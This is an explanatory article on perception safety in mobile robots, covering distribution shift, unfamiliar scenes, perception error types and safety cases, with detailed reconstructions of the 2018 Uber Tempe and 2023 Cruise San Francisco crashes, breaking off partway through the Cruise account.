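# Safety of perception in mobile robots: changing environments and scenes the robot has not seen before

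## How a mobile robot perceives its surroundings, and what makes a scene unfamiliar

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under the control of software. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse carriers, legged inspection machines and underwater survey vehicles. Their cameras, laser scanners, radar or sonar produce streams of numbers. The *perception component* is the software that turns these numbers into a description of what objects are nearby, where they are, how they are moving and which space is free. The rest of the robot's software acts on that description.

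Most perception components now use machine learning. Engineers collect example images or scans, people label what is in them, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The trained component usually works well on scenes that resemble the examples. A *scene* is everything relevant around the robot at one moment, including the objects and their layout, the weather, the light and temporary arrangements such as roadworks. An *unseen scene* is one that is not represented in the data used to build or test the perception component. Robots that work outside fenced-off factory cells keep meeting unseen scenes because streets and hospitals are *non-stationary environments*, where the kinds of scene that occur, or how often each kind occurs, change over time. This is a safety problem because a wrong description of an unseen scene can lead to a wrong movement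 within seconds.

### From a depth image to a turning wheel

In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) built the perception component for a hospital robot, as part of a German project on robots that carry deliveries and guide people to treatment rooms. Their software sorts people into five classes: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing, people on crutches and people with walking frames.

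A camera one metre above the floor takes fifteen depth images a second, whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. The team used depth alone to protect patients' privacy. The detection stage converts each image into a cloud of points, removes the floor, groups the rest into clusters and lays rectangular templates over each cluster. It passes about 450 candidate regions per image to the classification stage, where a neural network scores every region for each of the five classes and for "background". The network then outputs a box, a label and a position for each person it finds.

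Individual detections can come and go between frames, so a tracking stage links them over time. Vasquez and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard method that blends a predicted position with a measured one according to how reliable each is. A second filter keeps a running probability for each class, based on how often the network had confused one class with another on labelled images. The tracker outputs one record per person, such as someone three metres ahead, approaching at half a metre per second, who is probably on crutches but possibly a pedestrian.

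The robot then uses that record to predict where people will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that they keep moving at their current velocity, an assumption already built into the Kalman filter. The label can improve this prediction. *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments* (Kollmitz, 2021), a thesis that develops the same system further, points out that people with walking aids tend to walk more slowly and that knowing about an impairment helps a robot anticipate how someone will move. The planner uses the predicted positions and a map of free space to choose a route and a speed, which the controller turns into commands to the wheels.

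Some robots have no such chain. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes household robot arms in which a single network maps sensor readings directly to actions. When such a robot fails, engineers have no list of labelled objects to inspect.

### Why an error costs more on a moving machine

The same kind of network could sort a photo archive, where a wrong label would put a picture in the wrong folder and someone could move it back later. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) distinguishes computer vision, which translates images into information, from robotic vision, which translates images into actions. A robot that acts on a wrong label may already be moving when the error is found, and it needs room to stop.

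How much room follows from school physics. A robot that travels at speed v covers the distance v × t during its reaction time t. If it then brakes at a constant deceleration a, it needs v/a seconds to come to rest, at an average speed of v/2. The stopping distance is therefore

d = v t + v²/(2a)

We assume the hospital robot moves at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, gently enough to keep its load upright. A new depth image arrives every 67 milliseconds, and Vasquez and colleagues measured 43 milliseconds for detection and classification on a computer with a strong graphics card. We also assume another 190 milliseconds for tracking, planning and the response of the brakes. These delays add up to t = 0.3 seconds, so the robot travels d = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres before it stops.

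The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and a person approaching at half a metre per second covers 0.65 metres in that time, so the gap at the start has to be at least 1.45 metres. If the perception component misses the person for one more second, the necessary gap grows to almost 3 metres. Speed affects stopping distance more than delay does, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2 metres per second, the robot alone needs 2.6 metres to stop. The slower detection method that Vasquez and colleagues compared with theirs took 297 milliseconds per image, which would add about 25 centimetres at 1 metre per second.

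Movement also changes what the sensors pick up next. If the robot turns to pass something it has labeled a pedestrian, and the turn takes the crutches out of the camera's view, the next images lack the evidence that could have corrected the label. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge the whole robot as it runs in a feedback loop over time. Measuring a network's accuracy on independently drawn images leaves out the effect of one output on the next input.

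Perception is easier for a robot that is standing still, as the guidance trial that Vasquez and colleagues ran in their own building shows. The robot waited near the entrance, watched an area three metres in front of it, and led pedestrians to the stairs and people with mobility aids to the lift. It chose the right destination in all thirteen runs, two of which involved crutches. But it set off only after it had observed for four seconds and the probability of one class had passed 90 per cent. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would have travelled four metres in that time.

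### How surroundings change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The term covers several quite different events. Sinha and colleagues distinguish them using probability notation, where x is the input (the image) and y is the correct answer (the label).

In a covariate shift, known things look different. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the correct answer for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Rain and dusk cause this kind of shift in the images from a driverless car's camera. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

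In a label shift, known things become more or less frequent but look the same, so p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. A pedestrian detector meets this kind of change when it moves to a country with more people on foot. Frequency affects the right answer whenever an image is ambiguous. In an invented example for the hospital robot, a certain blurred outline appears in 25 per cent of images of people on crutches and in 5 per cent of images of pedestrians. Where one person in twenty uses crutches, the outline has a probability of about 21 per cent of belonging to a crutch user, and "pedestrian" is the better guess. On an orthopaedic ward where three in ten use crutches, the probability rises to 68 per cent, so the robot should answer "crutch user" for the same image.

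A concept shift changes the relation between input and answer, p(y | x). Suppose road workers close a lane for the day, and their cones stand beyond the range of an approaching driverless car's camera. The camera image is the same as yesterday's, when the lane was open, but the correct answer is now that the lane is closed. Concept shifts can also happen gradually. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose motors wear out, so that a learned model of how it responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

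Finally, a scene may contain a kind of thing that the model has no category for, such as a person using a mobility aid. Mohr (2023), in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety*, reports that people with mobility aids are highly underrepresented in common detection datasets, if they appear at all. To help fill this gap, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed and labelled nine categories of pedestrian, including users of canes, walkers and wheelchairs, but not users of crutches. A robot that relied on a detector with those nine categories could not correctly label the person on crutches in the hospital corridor, however clear the image.

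Real changes often combine these types. Snow, for example, changes how a road looks, keeps cyclists at home and covers the lane markings.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as misclassified

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike the training data. A model may still handle such an input correctly, and it may make mistakes on familiar ones, so familiarity alone does not establish that a robot is safe. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and show that this set overlaps with the set of familiar inputs but is not identical to it.

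| | The label is right | The label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The input resembles the training data** | A person in a wheelchair, a class in the training data, receives the label "wheelchair" | A person on crutches, also a class in the training data, receives the label "pedestrian" |
| **The input is unlike the training data** | A pedestrian in harsher glare than any training image shows still receives the label "pedestrian" | A person on crutches meets a detector that has no class for crutches |

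The top right cell covers many real cases. Vasquez and colleagues trained their network on people with crutches, yet before any filtering over time it labelled 23.8 per cent of crutch users as pedestrians and 26.8 per cent as people pushing a wheelchair. The network therefore mislabelled about half of the crutch users, even though they were familiar to it. Sinha and colleagues explain more generally that a finite set of examples contains few instances of anything rare, so a model can fail on rare inputs even when the world has not changed.

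Guérin and colleagues give a simple demonstration of the bottom left cell, where the input is unfamiliar but the model is still right. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the original images to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 per cent. The network was therefore wrong on some ordinary images and right on more than a third of the most distorted ones. The experiment also shows how hard it is to say where unfamiliarity begins. After the first step the images are visibly different, yet the network still labels four in five correctly, so any line between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" along that scale is a choice. A wholly new class is the clear case, because the model cannot give a label it does not have and the bottom left cell is therefore empty by definition.

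The distinction matters for a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the perception system's output during operation and raises an alarm when that output should not be trusted. An alarm that responds only to unfamiliarity would halt the robot for the pedestrian in the glare but not for the crutch user with the wrong label.

### Kinds of perception error

Two errors that count the same in a test can affect a robot's path very differently. The simplest error is to miss an object. If the planner receives no record of a person, it treats the floor where they stand as free space, and the robot may drive there. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors designed for driverless cars and found that they performed worst when something hid the joints of the lower body. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back.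 A patient who crosses the corridor behind a linen trolley meets both conditions. Tracking helps with brief gaps, because a Kalman filter can carry a person forward through a few images without a detection. On a test set with many such obstructions, the Kalman filter and the class filter together raised the share of people that the system of Vasquez and colleagues found from 65 to 73 per cent.

When a robot labels an obstacle wrongly, it has the position right but may predict the wrong behaviour. It might give a person on crutches only the space and time that suit a healthy adult, or lead them to the stairs. Labels can also change from one image to the next. *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (University of York, 2018) includes an illustration by Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, in which a network rates an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and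 then, in an almost identical frame, as 26 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 per cent likely to be a road sign. A robot that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign may fail to predict that the person could step off the kerb. The effect of such a change depends on the tracker. Vasquez and colleagues match detections to tracks by position and keep the class in a separate filter, so a change of label does not alter the person's recorded movement.

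Errors of position and speed are harder to spot in test results, because a box can fit a person in the image perfectly while the estimated distance is wrong. Kollmitz's best detector for colour images scored 96.5 out of 100 for finding and labelling people in the picture, but 91.6 when a detection counted only if its distance was also correct to within half a metre. (The two scores rest on slightly different sets of detections, so the gap is approximate.) Half a metre is a large part of a stopping distance of 0.8 metres. The older detector was more precise on average but produced a few errors of several metres, probably because it had measured the distance to something other than the person. Speed estimates that assume constant velocity can also be wrong, because someone on crutches, for example, swings forward and rests with every step.

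Finally, a robot can identify every object correctly and still misread the scene as a whole. A detector registers four cones around a wet patch of floor as four small obstacles, and a planner with no other information may route the robot between them. Evidence on this kind of error comes from a related field. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about street images to warn pedestrians with low vision. One question was, in effect, whether the way ahead was a pavement or instead a road or unpaved ground. The model recognised only 24 per cent of the images that showed no pavement, although it was comparatively good at detecting vehicles and pedestrians.

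### What an average score conceals

Developers commonly summarise a perception component's performance as its average score on a test set. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) points out that developers usually split one large dataset into training and test parts, so both come from the same distribution, and assume that every input belongs to a known category. A high score therefore gives little indication of how the component will perform on places and objects that the dataset lacks.

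The number is also misleading about what the dataset does contain. If 50 images in 1,000 show stairs, a program that always answers "no stairs" is 95 per cent accurate but never finds a staircase. The warning system for people with low vision had a similar result. Its accuracy on stairs was 0.95, but its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.18. For construction zones, it found 17 per cent of the real cases.

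An average over classes can also hide poor performance on one of them. Liu and colleagues compared seven detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects with few false alarms and well-placed boxes. The best detector averaged 49.5 over nine categories, but it scored 74.4 for a wheelchair user together with the person pushing and only 8.8 for a person with a cane. No detector scored above 14 for people with canes, whom the detectors often mistook for ordinary pedestrians. The data came from one car park on one day, with graduate students acting the parts and a camera four metres up a pole. The exact scores would differ on a robot, but canes would be a problem there too because they are thin and fill very few pixels.

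An average over images does not show when the errors happened. A detector that finds the person in 95 per cent of 1,000 images misses 50. Scattered misses are harmless to a robot with a decent tracker, but 50 in a row, at 15 images per second, leave it without a fresh detection for 3.3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 3.3 metres in that time, four times its stopping distance.

### Limits of operation, fallbacks and safety cases

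Since no test set contains every scene, engineers restrict where a robot may work. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, light) in which a robot is designed to operate. For the hospital robot, it might be level, lit corridors at no more than 1 metre per second. An ODD narrows the range of scenes but does not establish that the perception component is reliable within that range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that, in aircraft, an image can look valid and yield a confident output even when the network's internal representation lacks the features needed for a sound answer.

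A *fallback manoeuvre* is what the robot does when it can no longer continue safely, such as stopping or pulling over. Rahman and colleagues also mention handing control to a human operator or to a simpler system that can do less but is safe. The right choice depends on the robot and the place. A robot in a corridor can usually stand still, though perhaps not in front of a fire door, but a drone uses up its battery while it hovers.

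A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety case for the hospital robot could claim that the robot detects any person in its path, on crutches or not, from at least 1.45 metres away. The evidence would have to cover detection distance and the length of the gaps between detections, separately for each group of people, in the corridors and lighting where the robot will run. An average precision of 49.5, or of 96.5, would not establish the claim.

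## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: how changing labels hid a pedestrian's path

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

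The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded, in steps as short as a tenth of a second. The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras, and none reported a fault. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her until the collision. But it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

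### What the software recorded

The perception component labelled every detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The software then assigned the object a goal, the typical behaviour of that kind of object in that place. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane received the goal of driving along the lane. To predict a path, the software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

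| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates the object's speed; the car continues |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays where it is | The software starts a new object with no history; the car continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | The software drops the history; the car continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | The car continues |
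| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and moving along the left lane | The software drops the history at each switch; the car continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | The software drops the history; the car continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The car continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane | The software plans to steer around it on the right |
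| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Steering around it is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking for one second |

The car travelled at 44 to 45 mph for most of this time. It slowed slightly towards the end because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The pedestrian was about three metres from the central reservation when the system first detected her, according to the NTSB, and the SUV hit her in the right-hand lane. Given the lane widths in the report, she moved 7 to 11 metres across the road in 5.6 seconds, which is an ordinary to brisk walking pace. No prediction in the table includes this crossing movement. The software treated her as a stationary object or as traffic moving in the same direction as the SUV. Even the last prediction, which triggered the emergency response, apparently had her riding along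 the SUV's lane rather than across it.

### Three design rules

The hospital robot uses separate filters for movement and label, so a wrong label need not produce a wrong path. Uber's software, however, stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. Estimating a velocity requires at least two positions at different times, and after each change the software had only one. The NTSB does not say why Uber designed it this way. One possible reason is that a sudden change of label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, which would make the old positions misleading.

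Even when a label lasted, the software built up only a very short history under it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had held the label "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, during which Herzberg had walked roughly half a metre. With so little evidence of sideways movement, the software seems to have based its prediction on the assigned goal, which for vehicles and bicycles in a lane was to follow that lane.

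The label "other" caused a different problem because the software assigned unknown objects no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. It ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone but dangerous when the unidentified object is moving. In the row for 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass what it took to be a stationary object on the right, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, into the gap the plan relied on. The plan stopped working 0.3 seconds later.

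Uber had also given the software no goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. This rule never applied to Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB is not quite consistent about how the rule and the missing label are connected. In one passage it attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another it explains that the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but could not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Either way, the rule limits how much a correct label would have helped. Away from a crosswalk, the software could use only a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. If the label had switched between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", her path would have been just as hard to predict.

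It is therefore not clear that Herzberg was an out-of-distribution input. The NTSB does not report whether Uber's training data included people pushing bicycles at night, but it does establish that people crossing outside crosswalks were foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber used moving dummies to train operators for it. The company's stated operating conditions also allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph. More training images might have made the label more stable, but they would not have changed the rules, which did not assign crossing as a goal to a person in the middle of the road.

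### How late the car could still have stopped

Uber limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g). It also limited the rate at which deceleration could increase, known as jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). The stopping-distance formula in the previous section assumes that full braking begins at once, so here it needs an extra term for the gradual build-up of braking.

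The NTSB did not publish the following calculation, which is the author's own. If v is the speed, a the limit on deceleration and j the limit on jerk, then braking takes t = a/j seconds to reach full strength, and the stopping distance is

d = (v t − j t³/6) + (v − j t²/2)²/(2a)

At 44.6 mph, v is 19.9 metres per second. Braking builds up over 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, during which the car covers about 26 metres and slows to 15 metres per second. It needs another 16 metres to stop from there. The total is about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. Other limits give very different results:

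| Braking from 44.6 mph | Stopping distance | Equivalent travel time at 44.6 mph |
|---|---|---|
| All the grip available (0.92 g, as Tempe police measured it), at once | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| 7 m/s², at once | 28 m | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ (Uber's settings at the time) | 42 m | 2.1 s |

The jerk limit makes a ride smoother, but in an emergency it added 14 metres to the car's stopping distance, more than the limit on deceleration did.

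Even with these settings, the car still had enough room to stop during most of the time that Herzberg was in view. The software had about 3.5 seconds between first detecting her and the last moment when braking could have stopped the car. This figure leaves out the computer's own delay, which would use up a few tenths of a second. In those 3.5 seconds, the label changed from vehicle to other and back, switched several more times, and then became bicycle. Only two changes came later, at 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. A prediction based only on her movement, without a label, could have triggered braking within the limits of these settings.

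### One second without braking

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision. Stopping in that distance required a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², above Uber's limit. Uber defined any such case as an emergency, which triggered what the company called *action suppression*. The software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

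The software would then brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

These rules worked poorly together because an emergency began only when the necessary braking already exceeded the limits, and waiting a second normally meant the car had to brake even harder. The car could therefore brake hard after the pause mainly when the danger had eased on its own, for instance because the person had moved away. In Tempe, the car travelled 19 metres during the pause. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with less than 4 metres left. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

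By the author's estimate from the recorded speeds, ending the suppression of braking would have helped only a little unless Uber had also raised its jerk limit. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact with Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ would have reduced the speed at impact to between 30 and 35 mph. With a limit of 20 m/s³, the speed would have fallen to the low twenties, leaving about a third of the energy of a 39 mph impact.

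### False braking and missed hazards

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because its experimental software sometimes raised false alarms, and it wanted to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason can cause a crash behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

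Any planner that acts on uncertain perception faces this trade-off. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm from braking hard for a false one. Braking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F/(F + M). If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds about one in a thousand. The policy could then be right even if nearly all emergency stops were false. Developers may understandably dislike such a policy, because they see every false stop but very few of the collisions it prevents.

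Waiting for more evidence can improve a braking decision, but the wait is more dangerous when the obstacle is closer. Waiting one second at 100 metres leaves plenty of room to stop, but at 22 metres it uses up nearly all the room. Uber's software waited only in emergencies, when by definition it had the least room. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable from a technical perspective in a system that still makes many errors. It objected to combining this with the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which left the operator as the only protection.

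There were also options between an emergency stop and no response, such as gentle braking. When a label switches several times within a second, the switching is evidence that the software cannot reliably identify the object. If the car had begun to slow at 2 m/s², as in ordinary braking for a traffic light, when the switching started 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the crash site about a second later and at about 24 mph (again the author's arithmetic). Herzberg would have been more than a metre further along her path, and the software would have had an extra second to correct its prediction. But the car would also slow for other objects with unstable labels, and the NTSB does not report how common they were in ordinary traffic.

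The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have performed with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to get out of its way, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

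Volvo's simulated system began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome must come from how the two systems braked. But Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also close to 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo specified the pedestrian function. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give the simulation's results some support. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

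### What Uber changed, and what its simulation claimed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with new software. This software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber first shortened the suppression period and then removed it. The software could now brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s² (the NTSB doesn't mention a change), the stopping distance from 44.6 mph fell from 42 to 32 metres. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands, so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on.

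At investigators' request, Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data from the crash. The company reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision. At about 88 metres, the car would have had twice the room it needed to stop, even under the old limits.

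The result is plausible but limited as evidence. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers had good reason to study this scene while they changed the software. Success on a known failure is weak evidence that the software would handle an unfamiliar scene. The result also cannot show which change was responsible. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, notes that the September version contained changes besides those to prediction and braking. Since this version labelled Herzberg correctly, part of the improvement probably came from better perception.

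Uber also reported that false alarms, its original reason for the suppression, had not increased after it was removed. But the company was now testing in much easier conditions, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices. At that speed the car can stop in about 11 metres, so the software has longer to check a hazard before hard braking becomes necessary. The finding does not show how often the same software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph in Tempe.

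### The operator and the company

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Its statement of probable cause does not mention labels or predictions. A television show was streaming on the phone for the whole drive. The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, just before radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before it.

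An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. The last 74 metres of road before the crash site were straight and lit by street lights, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious because it appears to take the time the car would need to reach the crash site at constant speed and subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for a full emergency stop. (This figure is unrelated to the 2.1 seconds of travel calculated above.) A braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as a car at constant speed. Based on the distances, the driver had more than 2.5 seconds to start braking fully.

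Besides the operator's distraction, the NTSB listed three contributing failures at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cited research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improvements in Uber's software would have made the operator, its main protection against the remaining errors, less likely to notice them.

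Several of Uber's decisions added to this risk. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against phone use. The group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB traced all three contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture.

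It also named two factors outside the company. Herzberg crossed where signs prohibited it, with a blood methamphetamine level that strongly indicated impairment, and Arizona's transport department had not adequately supervised automated vehicle testing. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

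In its findings, the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that its system would mislabel a person crossing the road and mispredict their path. The agency expected an experimental system to make such errors, and criticised Uber for removing protections against them: Volvo's emergency braking, hard braking to make a crash less severe, and the second employee in the car.

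In letters of December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the federal road safety regulator to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and it asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. None of its six recommendations sets a minimum standard for perception. In its final report, the NTSB acknowledged that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure of how well a driving system detects objects, labels them and predicts their paths.

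## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: a misread collision and a harmful fallback manoeuvre

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car, which had nobody on board, braked but ran over her before it stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). She suffered severe injuries. Uber's software in Tempe had responded too late. Cruise's car also braked late, but it then did further harm by pulling over, a fallback manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk.

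The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's report, with parts blacked out, alongside a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two documents' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

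### From first detection to final stop

The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Pedestrian and Nissan | Cruise software | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She walks towards the junction | Detects her by lidar, labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her | Slowing for a red light |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Predicts that she will be out of the way in time | Rises from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
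| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | Keeps tracking her and steers slightly to the right | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Predicts that neither will enter the car's path | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her along | Loses track of her, then detects her intermittently | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Does not brake | 18.4 mph |
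| −0.3 | She lies in the lane | Labels her a pedestrian for the last time | About 19 mph |
| −0.25 | She lies in the lane | Detects occupied space and commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side collision | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking | Falling |
| 1.78 | She is under the car | Brings the car to its first stop | 0 |
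| 1.83 | The car starts dragging her | Begins to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | She is still under the car | Registers a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | She is trapped under the rear of the car | Brings the car to its final stop | 0 |

Exponent found no fault in the car's hardware or software that could have contributed to the crash. The software carried out a response that Cruise had designed for a different kind of collision.

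### Losing track of a person in plain view

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the perception component had tracked her without difficulty for more than 35 seconds. It did so without the label changes that, in the Tempe crash, had kept the software from predicting Elaine Herzberg's path correctly. The weakness at this stage was in prediction, because the software checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Their predicted paths had been consistent with a collision since 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

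The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds before she fell into the Cruise car's lane. Software trained mostly on people who stand and walk had presumably not seen such a scene before. The tracker could not use her earlier walking speed to predict how she would move on top of a car. Koopman argues that the software should still have allowed for a person nearby, since someone who vanishes from tracking just after a car has hit them is probably only a few metres away.

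Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's treated any unidentified obstacle as a possible *vulnerable road user*, meaning a person outside a vehicle. This safeguard made the car brake even though the software had lost the correct label, but the braking command came so late that the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment she landed. That left no time to detect her on the ground first. Responding to the Nissan's collision would have allowed another 2.1 seconds. Exponent concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even with such a response, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure.

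The car's speed also left it less time to brake. Koopman points out that the car accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Using the recorded speeds, Koopman estimates that if the car had held 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 6.5 metres. The software would then have had more than a second to request braking, which took it about half a second in the actual crash.

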